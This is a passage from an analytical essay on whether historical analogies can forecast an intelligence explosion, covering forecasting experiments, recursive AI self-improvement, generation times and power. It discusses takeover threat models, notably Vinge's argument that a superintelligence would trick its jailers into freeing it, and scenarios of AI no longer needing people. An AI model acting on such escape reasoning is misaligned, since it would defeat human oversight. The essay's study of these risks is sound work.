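| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players demand 55% of revenues | 25% | 18% | 57% |
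| Employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considers expensive new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker proposes a deal to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Country threatens to bomb its neighbour's dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The average advantage of 14 percentage points is encouraging but fragile. If the procedure made no difference, each of the eight gaps would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 256 possible combinations. In 11 of these, the average advantage is at least as large as the observed one, a chance of about 4%. The chance of an average gap at least that large in either direction is about 9%. Most of the advantage also comes from two conflicts, those over the players' pay and the dam. Without them it falls to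 about 5 points.

Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experts to forecast with or without analogies. If they asked an expert for analogies and the expert could think of none, they counted the forecast as unaided. The group using analogies therefore consisted of people who happened to know of similar cases, and who might have done better with any method.

The same problem affects the finding that several analogies are better than one. Experts who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. But the rule normally used only the highest-rated analogy. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. A longer list may help because it is more likely to include a close match, or experts who list more analogies may simply know more. The most accurate forecasts, at 60%, came from experts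 who had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one, but there were only 23 such forecasts.

Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues improved the forecasts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study in which high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28% of the time) than low-confidence ones (41%).

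Some evidence supports fixing the rule in advance. In 22 cases, the experts' forecasts contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. However, analogies may not be the best tool for forecasting conflicts. INFORMS reports that a form of role-playing reduced errors by 47%, while structured analogies reduced them by 21% in Green and Armstrong's study.

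A later test provides much weaker evidence for forecasting by analogy than its headline figures suggest. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2019), asked business students how many of its scientific aims a disguised space mission would achieve. Accuracy was 22.6% without analogies, 27.3% with them, and 57.1% when the students discussed their analogies in groups. The first increase occurred only because fewer people answered in the second round, with 12 of 53 correct in the first and 12 of 44 in the second. There were at most eight groups, and they were answering the question for the third time, with two hours to work and internet access.

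### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped design a new curriculum for Israeli schools. He asked each member of his team how long their proposal would take to prepare, and they predicted between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an experienced curriculum developer, how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but he hadn't used this base rate in his own prediction. The team took eight years.

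In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others tested whether training could correct this habit. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants forecast 199 events. A typical question was whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Unlike Green and Armstrong, the researchers assigned people to training at random. Almost 1,600 people took part in the first year. One version of the training lasted about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, and avoid errors such as overconfidence.

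The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5. In the first year, untrained people who worked alone averaged 0.44 in the first week of a question, and those with this training averaged 0.40. Elite teams drawn from the first year's top performers averaged 0.25 in the second year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over all four years of the tournament.

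This is much better evidence than the studies of structured analogies, but the effect is modest, and reference classes were only one part of the training. They should help most when a question first opens and specific news is scarce. In the first year, however, training helped from the first week to the last, and in the second it clearly helped only in the middle of a question's life. So the timing is no evidence that reference classes were responsible. Training also doesn't solve the reference class problem, since people who know they need a class can still choose a bad one.

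### Condorcet's virtuous cycle

Questions that stay open for a few months are very different from a forecast of an intelligence explosion. The only evidence on longer forecasts is the record of people who made them. One of the earliest was the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who wrote a history of human progress in the 1790s and predicted that it would accelerate. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that he was also the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically.

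The model starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging a statement correctly, independently of everyone else. The majority in a group of three is then right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. Condorcet thought that better collective judgement would improve education and medicine. People would become more knowledgeable and more numerous, which would improve their collective judgement again. Resources might limit the population, but knowledge could keep growing. As evidence of acceleration, he noted that people leaving school in his day could know more mathematics than Newton had.

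Condorcet describes a feedback loop resembling Kremer's theory that larger populations produce more ideas. But the jury theorem gives no explosion by itself, because a probability can't rise above 1. Prasad calls the approach to 1 "Condorcet's singularity", but the curve flattens out, whereas the one in Ord's equation becomes vertical when r is greater than 1. The theorem also requires independent judgements, so a million copies of one AI system that all made the same mistakes would be no better than one copy.

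Condorcet expected average lifespans to keep rising forever and education to improve people's natural abilities. Life expectancy in France has more than doubled since he wrote, so he was right about its direction. But he gave no dates or rates, and his success on lifespans is not evidence that intelligence will explode.

### Henry Adams and the square root of time

Adams was much more specific. Fisher and Severini recount that he extended his law of acceleration from coal to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as a law of physics. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, which ended in 1900. An electrical phase would last about 17 years, and a final phase of about four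 years would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025.

Adams's rule has no causal basis, and the date it predicts depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. The year 2025 has passed without coal or thought reaching the limit he predicted. Rapid progress in AI around that date does not vindicate him, because his calculation did not include any cause of that progress.

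The inventor Ray Kurzweil later offered a better answer to the objection that every trend ends. He accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects each to be replaced by one that improves faster, leading to a singularity in the mid-2040s. Such replacements have happened repeatedly in computing. But his answer also makes the law hard to refute, because whenever a technology levels off, a believer can say that its successor has yet to appear.

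### A century of predicted catastrophes

Predictions that technology would destroy civilisation have also failed so far. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 magazine essay, finds no popular fear of this kind in the early Industrial Revolution. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, many people feared that ever stronger weapons would end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The essay argues that people are drawn to such predictions, but accepts that each one should be judged on its own reasoning.

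The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate risk. If ten predicted catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening, there would be a 35% chance that none of them did. With a 1% chance each, it would be 90%. Ten failed predictions therefore favour the lower risk by less than three to one if the cases are independent. The evidence is weaker still if they are related, as fears about weapons in 1920 and 1960 clearly are. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

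Some of these predictions were partly right, and others remain untested. People in the 1920s correctly expected more destructive weapons, and some foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what it would achieve. Predictions about the effects of a full nuclear war are untested because nobody has fought one.

### Five famous predictions about AI

Confident predictions that progress would stop have failed too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people.

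The review by Armstrong and colleagues shows how hard it was to pick the good forecasters in advance. In 1955 a group of leading scientists proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College and expected significant progress towards machines that could use language and improve themselves. They were far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues judge that their forecast would have seemed the most reliable at the time. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field, compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. He was right about the difficulties of the following decades, although AI systems now do many things he thought computers could not.

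Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions from 1999. The predictions held up surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. Their review also found that predictions of when human-level AI would arrive varied enormously, and that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. The review is now twelve years old and offers little evidence about forecasters who have today's measurements of AI, but it does show that neither expertise nor reputation was a reliable guide without them.

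Armstrong and colleagues also propose a test for forecasts that extend a historical pattern without explaining it. The forecaster asks whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this to Hanson's sequence of growth modes. A different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe might have industrialised later without coal. If so, the pattern depends heavily on luck. The test relies on guesses about what could have happened, but it is useful for exposing assumptions. The test seems to weaken Hanson's dates more than his speed-ups, because a delay in farming would not by itself change how much faster a farming economy grows.

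### From conflicts to an intelligence explosion

The experiments support modest advice for anyone comparing an intelligence explosion with the past. Forecasters should look for several analogies, because an irrelevant cue may be the only reason a particular one came to mind. They should choose the cases, and the rule for using them, before seeing what forecast they produce. They should also match cases by mechanism, though this advice rests on Bartha's and Norton's arguments and on failures such as Adams's rather than on the experiments. Green and Armstrong's experts rated overall similarity, so their study didn't test whether matching by mechanism works better.

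These accuracy figures do not apply to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Questions in the first two years of Tetlock's tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Green and Armstrong gave their experts between three and six possible outcomes, and there are thousands of pay disputes and takeovers to learn from. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) suggest that when no reference class exists, people can use Bayesian methods, which means stating a probability based on the available evidence and revising it as more arrives. This makes the forecast explicit, but the starting probability may still be inaccurate.

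Green and Armstrong's best results also came from people with direct experience of their closest analogy. Nobody has experience of an intelligence explosion, and the people who lived through the arrival of farming left no written account of it. Forecasters could still test their analogies on shorter-term questions about AI, such as how much a company's next model will reduce the time its researchers need for a typical project.

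## Ways a superintelligence would differ from every past case

Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, warned in 2026 that past technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. Cybernews adds that comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution gives people a false sense of security. Kishtainy takes a middle position, arguing that AI is probably a new method of invention as well as a new technology, but that its full effects should still take time because the economy has to reorganise around it. Past revolutions also differed in speed. Information technology raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early years.

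AI could have faster and larger effects than steam and still follow the same pattern. The difference would then be one of degree, and it may make a historical lesson stronger. For example, threshing machines took farm labourers' winter work, and a machine that also took their summer work would presumably have angered them more.

Other differences remove the reason a historical pattern held. Most people who lost jobs to past machines eventually found other work, or their children did, because the machines could do only some tasks. The economist Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that people moved from manual jobs into jobs that required intelligence. If AI outperforms people at those jobs too, they may have no other kind of work to move into, and past recoveries would be weak evidence that workers will recover again.

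### Researchers that improve themselves

Human brains have hardly changed since the first farmers, even though people have since invented writing, science and computers. In Yudkowsky's account, which Hanson quotes and answers in Overcoming Bias' *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, the great accelerations came when an innovation improved the process of innovation itself, as sex did for natural selection and science did for human thought. He considers even these changes shallow, because the underlying workings of natural selection and the brain stayed the same. An AI that could redesign itself completely could change its underlying workings too, so he sees no reason for the next acceleration to resemble earlier ones.

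Hanson treated this as a theory that history could test. If the theory were right, the largest rises in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found a poor match. Farming and industry sped up growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Farming also began thousands of years before writing. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places before industry, with little effect, so Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support.

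This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's account of the past, but it doesn't remove the difference he pointed out. Writing and science didn't change the brain, so we can't tell from their effects what happens when the researcher improves too.

Hanson's more useful objection is that an AI that can change any part of itself may not know which changes would help. Surgeons can already alter a human brain, but none knows how to make a patient better at physics. Unlike surgeons, though, AI developers can try a thousand changes on copies of a system and keep the ones that work.

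Some sceptics reply that self-improvement is old. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes three ways for AI to improve AI: through better code and designs, through data, and through many systems that divide up the work. It matches all three to processes thought to have raised human intelligence. The blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarises the view that civilisation has long been improving itself, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns have kept its progress linear or made it level off. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that science has progressed linearly, even though each generation builds on earlier results and the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

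Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold every decade. Science has no agreed scale, so Chollet's straight line for scientific progress is weak evidence against an explosion.

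The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives firmer evidence that research gets harder in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving only by spending far more on it. Thorstad expects AI research to become harder in the same way.

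The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. Suppose each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, and twice as many researchers had worked twice as fast. The next doubling would have taken 57% as long as the last, even with the extra research it required. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work. Chip companies had to recruit and pay their extra researchers, whereas each improvement an AI company makes to its AI might supply the extra researchers for the next.

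This calculation overstates how much AI would speed up progress. Doubling a workforce rarely doubles its output, and better chips need new factories as well as new ideas. Chan and colleagues' estimates for AI software are also much closer to the threshold where progress stops accelerating. Still, the calculation shows that an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find.

There is little evidence so far that AI can sustain such a loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program, and some of its changes make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that such systems are nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, and that people who predict one should explain how it would produce new concepts. The agent also leaves its underlying language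 model unchanged, and Ord expects loops with that limitation to run out of improvements quickly. The sensible test in *From Grind to Grasp* requires more than one successful step, because each system in a sequence must help build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

Recursion, in which AI research improves the AI doing the research, is the difference most likely to make past growth rates useless as a forecast. In Kremer's theory, better technology led to more researchers but not to cleverer ones. If AI research also makes the researchers cleverer, past growth rates can't be used to estimate the speed of an intelligence explosion, but this is not evidence that one will happen.

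### A century of events in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in a single decade. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if his side had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

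MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up but people wouldn't. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but shorter, because leaders such as President Kennedy would also have thought ten times as fast. The second version of their thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, which may be one reason it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

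MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. In 2025 they estimated that human effort grows by less than 5% a year. Companies were expanding the computing power that runs AI models about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of that computing power could do about ten times as much work as it could the year before. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. Once the total effort of AI researchers matched that of people, the world's research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

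*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the idea that more copies of an AI would speed up discovery. Copies can share routine work such as testing settings, but the paper argues that a new insight comes from a chain of thought that can't be divided. Faster thinking would still help, since an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days. The paper goes too far in concluding that extra copies don't help with insight at all, because a thousand researchers trying different ideas are more likely to find a good one than one researcher is. But it is right that 25 times as many researchers would not make 25 times as many discoveries.

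Very fast change would give less reason to expect that societies will have time to adapt, as Japan had after Perry's arrival. One reply is that slow institutions also delay the changes they have to deal with. For example, a new drug can't reach patients until a regulator approves it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, which depends on slow experiments. Interconnects' *when will average people feel ais* argues that society resists change more now than in earlier revolutions, which would make AI spread more slowly than history suggests. But institutions can also act quickly, as when companies developed and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines in less than a year.

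These replies work well for drugs and factories but are weak for AI research, which mostly needs no outside approval. The main limit on AI research is Ord's generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. When a microphone is thirty metres from its loudspeaker, feedback builds in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross that distance in each round. Some rounds of AI research take seconds, as when a system rewrites the instructions and tools that surround it. Developing better ways to train a model takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord thinks the quick loops would soon run out of gains if the rest of the process stayed the same.

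The table shows how much capability would grow in a year for rounds of different lengths.

| Length of one round | Rounds in a year | Growth if each round adds 20% | Growth if each round doubles capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 | 2.1 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 12 | 9 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 week | 52 | 13,000 times | 4.5 quadrillion times |

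The last figure is not a forecast, since gains that large would run into some other limit first. But the table does show that long rounds guarantee slow progress only if the gain per round is small. With four rounds a year, capability would grow sixteenfold in a year if each round doubled it.

The length of a round also matters in itself, because people have a chance to test each new system before it helps build the next. If each round took three months, a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would be four systems behind. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, so that they would at least know how long they have.

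Speed is a difference of degree, and it strengthens the old lesson that institutions lag behind technology. The only lesson it would overturn is the more comforting one that institutions eventually catch up, and only if each round of improvement takes less time than people need to notice a problem and respond. Rosen's warning therefore applies to reassuring comparisons but not to alarming ones.

### Rulers who no longer need people

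A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to manage his estate and a blacksmith to make his tools. Carvalho argues that the powerful have always depended on other people's work, and that this has limited how badly they could treat those people. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. AI and robots could end the dependence of the powerful on other people's work.

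A superintelligence with its own robots would not need people. Carvalho describes how human owners could reach the same position, in a scenario he presents as an unlikely worst case. A rich family owns a car factory, pays wages and taxes, and uses the profits to buy what it wants. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make more robots, which would grow its food and do its housework. The family would then have no reason to care whether anyone else was healthy or educated, and the state would have no wages or sales to tax. Robots could also replace soldiers, whose refusal to fight for their rulers has decided many revolutions.

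He exaggerates how well dependence has protected people. Slaves did much of the work in ancient Athens, as he notes, and they had no vote. People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to work, and usually only if many refuse together. Oil states are a partial precedent for rulers who can do without most people's labour, because oil earns a lot of money and takes few workers to extract. Many of these states give their citizens little say in government, but some spend heavily on them, so rulers who don't need their citizens' labour wouldn't necessarily abandon them.

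In every past case, the people who became unnecessary were replaced by other people, or by machines that people had to operate. The samurai had trained for years to fight with swords, but by the late nineteenth century peasant conscripts with rifles could beat them, and they lost their place in Japanese society. Japan's rulers still needed the conscripts. If machines replaced everyone at once, refusing to work or fight would no longer give anyone power.

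That is still some way off, because AI depends on many people. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, using equipment with parts from thousands of suppliers. Technicians keep the power stations running, and miners dig up the metals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI systems could do most of the research that improves them while still relying on human infrastructure. The loop of AI improving AI could therefore start years before AI could survive without people.

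People would have some leverage in those years, but they might not use it. A technician at a power station may not know what the data centre it supplies is doing, and would need a reason to cut off its power.

Even so, strikes and mutinies will remain good evidence of how people might resist an AI until robots can build and repair chip factories and power stations. Outsiders could see robots getting close to that point.

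### Humans and mice

The philosopher David Chalmers has considered a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. No two human groups have ever differed in intelligence by nearly that much. The Japanese could study American warships and build their own, which a mouse could not do with a mousetrap. With a gap that large, we couldn't infer from human conflicts that the weaker side can learn, find allies or negotiate.

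Thorstad replies that nobody has observed such a gap and that predicting one is a very strong claim about the future. That claim rests on the assumption that AI will keep growing more intelligent, at an exponential rate or faster, until it is far beyond people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He also doubts that such multiples always mean anything. If intelligence had risen in step with Moore's law, machines would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and it is hard to say what that would mean. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains.

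Some evidence, however, suggests that a small gain in ability might produce a large gain in results. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. But measures of scientific output partly reflect fame and good collaborators. A large lead in research is also not the same as a large lead in power, since the most productive scientists don't rule over their colleagues.

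Ord adds that an intelligence explosion could stop at almost any level. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could lose a game if it started from a bad enough position. Real systems might stall much earlier for lack of data or better hardware. A graph that rises towards infinity can also mislead. For example, the time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, even if it can do only one kind of task.

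A moderate gap in ability between AI and people would differ from past cases only in degree. Cortés and Pizarro had far smaller advantages than these forecasts describe, which makes their example more worrying. People might still escape as Japan did, by copying the stronger side, unless the gap were so wide that they could neither understand nor copy what the AI was doing. In that case, the closest precedent would be humans and chimpanzees.

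These differences are linked, because recursion is the main reason to expect both great speed and a great gap. If AI research turns out not to feed on itself, great speed and a great gap also become much less likely.

### Aims that no human rival had

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico wanted gold, converts and laborers, and they needed living Mexicans for most of that. Rivals in past conflicts also needed food and feared death, so each side could guess what would tempt or frighten the other. An AI might want something that no person has ever wanted, and it might not mind being switched off. In that case, the survival of most conquered peoples would be poor evidence that people would survive defeat by an AI.

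Like the gap in intelligence, this is an assumption about systems that don't exist yet. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that present systems improve at objectives people give them, such as predicting the next word. They also learn largely from human writing. But a system may pursue an objective in ways its designers didn't intend. Cybernews quotes Rosen as saying that the top experts "will give you 5 different answers" on whether anyone can align AI with human intentions. Their disagreement is a good reason not to assume that AI will share our aims, though it isn't evidence that its aims will be strange.

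Shared human needs have also been weak protection. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for his worst case is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. The colonisers were as human as their victims, and they wanted land that others were using. An AI with very strange aims could still need land, energy and metals, so the lesson that stronger groups often take what weaker ones have doesn't depend on human motives.

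Non-human aims would mainly invalidate historical lessons that rely on pity, fear or a need for subjects. Lessons about bargaining could still apply, because bargaining requires only that each side has something the other needs. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would have a reason to bargain with them whatever its aims, but it would lose that reason once its own machines could do the work.

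## Whether history can support predictions of an unprecedented event

Some objections to forecasting from history apply whatever a superintelligence would be like. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries not yet made. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, thought forecasts would fail once minds greater than ours were shaping events. Other critics think survivors see a distorted record of the past, or that people choose the precedents they find comforting.

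### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper summarized his argument that nobody can predict the course of human history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences that course, he reasoned, and nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow. He used "historicism" for the search for laws of history that would make such predictions possible.

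The second step is the important one. If people could work out today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. His companion asks what a wheel is, and he invents it by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub.

New knowledge can invalidate a forecast. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

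But Popper's argument applies more to what people will discover than to how fast they will discover it, and a forecast of an intelligence explosion is mainly about speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the methods engineers would use.

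Popper also objected to forecasts like Moore's on the ground that a trend is not a law. A trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change. But he accepted predictions that something will happen under stated conditions. The claim that AI progress will accelerate if λ exceeds β is such a prediction, unlike Henry Adams's date for the limit of thought.

Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks accused Ray Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. The accusation is fair, since Kurzweil traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". But sceptics also turn trends into laws. Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis thinks that anything subject to competition grows along an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected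 use to level off at about 72%. When Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92% of Americans used the internet and the share was still rising. Modis had presented his figure as a rough illustration, but the error shows that an S-curve needs as much justification as an exponential.

Popper also pointed out that a prediction can change what it predicts. If everyone believed that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, people would sell on the third day and prices would fall early. Forecasts about AI could instead help bring about what they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The evolution of human intelligence lacked this complication because nobody was forecasting it.

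### Vinge's wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the new minds would then drive progress and people would have to discard their old models of the world. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation quickly led them to things they could not imagine.

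His conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody can predict what a much greater mind will do. This is true of its individual decisions. Yudkowsky has used chess to distinguish predicting moves from predicting the outcome. A beginner who could predict every move of the world chess champion would play as well as the champion, but any beginner can predict with great confidence that he will lose. He can do this because he knows what the champion wants and which moves the rules allow. People might not know what a superintelligence wanted, but they would know some of its limits, such as the speed of light and the energy available on Earth.

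Prediction doesn't always require understanding. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, debated whether people could understand posthumans, the minds that would come after ours. A dog doesn't know why its owner goes to work, but it can learn when she comes home. But it learns this from hundreds of ordinary days, and people would have no such record of a superintelligence when the first one appeared.

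Vinge also predicts what would happen after the singularity. He admits that he can offer only analogies for what the world would be like a month or two later, and he chooses the rise of humankind. He considers how people treat animals to judge how badly humans might fare. He also argues that a superintelligence would escape from confinement, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years of his own time to devise advice that tricked them into freeing him. These may be good arguments, but someone who believes that all our models fail beyond a certain point can't rely on them.

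A weaker version of Vinge's claim is easier to defend. It holds that detailed forecasts about a world with superintelligence deserve very little confidence, but that broad ones deserve somewhat more, such as the forecast that people would find it hard to regain control once they had lost it.

The wall also leaves the period before superintelligence open to forecasting. Vinge listed signs that people should see on the way, including automation of higher and higher-level jobs. If the singularity were never going to happen, he would expect engineers to fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, and improvements in hardware to begin to level off in the early 2000s.

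### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

People who study past disasters are always descended from survivors. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this leads us to underestimate the risk of events that could have prevented us from existing.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets on which intelligent life would evolve if nothing interfered, and giant asteroids hit half of them before it can. If 90% of the impacts prevent intelligent life from evolving, 450 of the 500 planets that were hit never produce anyone to study the past. The other 50 do, as do the 500 planets that escaped. Intelligent beings on only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9%, find an impact in their history, although the true risk was 50%. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of impact.

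| Share of impacts that are fatal | Planets with intelligent life | Of these, planets that were hit | Share that find an impact in their past |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 47% |
| 90% | 550 | 50 | 9% |
| All | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The record is nearly accurate for disasters that usually leave survivors. For disasters that never do, it is clean however common they are.

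In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could discover their own extinction in the record, but he denies that this biases our estimates of the risk. He distinguishes our situation from survivorship bias, as when a researcher studies only companies that are still in business. That researcher will find surviving companies however risky business is. But people were not bound to exist on Earth, and if the risk of extinction had been high, there would probably be nobody here to ask about it. Our survival is therefore evidence that the risk was low.

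The disagreement can make a large difference. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. One gives an event that kills everyone a 10% chance each century, and the other gives it a 0.1% chance. The chance of surviving twenty centuries is 12% on the first theory and 98% on the second. If our survival counts as evidence, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to 11%. If we should ignore our survival, because anyone able to check would find that humanity had survived on either theory, the probability stays at 50%.

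Thomas's reasoning is more convincing when the question is about one particular planet. In the example with 1,000 planets, the bias looks obvious because some of them were almost certain to have survivors. An outsider who picked one planet in advance and then learned that it had survivors would have good reason to lower her estimate of the risk there. Philosophers still disagree about whether people on Earth are in her position, since those people could not have picked Earth before they existed.

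This dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. Past centuries had no AI capable of causing a catastrophe, so surviving them is almost no evidence about the risk from AI on either view.

The dispute matters more for the claim that humanity has survived every dangerous technology so far. Very few past technologies could plausibly have killed everyone, and nuclear weapons may be the only serious candidate. Even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, one or two survivals can't show that the next dangerous technology is safe.

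### Precedents chosen for their endings

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks that people often choose historical analogies because the endings console them. People who warn of a new fascism are invoking a movement that lost. Those who compare AI to the nuclear arms race are invoking a race that governments controlled. Talk of a middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich, implies that China will stop catching up and the old order of nations will return. Tooze thinks these endings are more comforting when left unstated. He adds that people talk about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, more than about Hiroshima.

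He also objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. The US government ran that project, and its scientists agonised over what they were making, whereas private fortunes, risky debt and financial engineering pay for AI. He repeats a colleague's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a huge stock market crash. This difference is important to whether a government would be willing to stop AI development, but it doesn't affect whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

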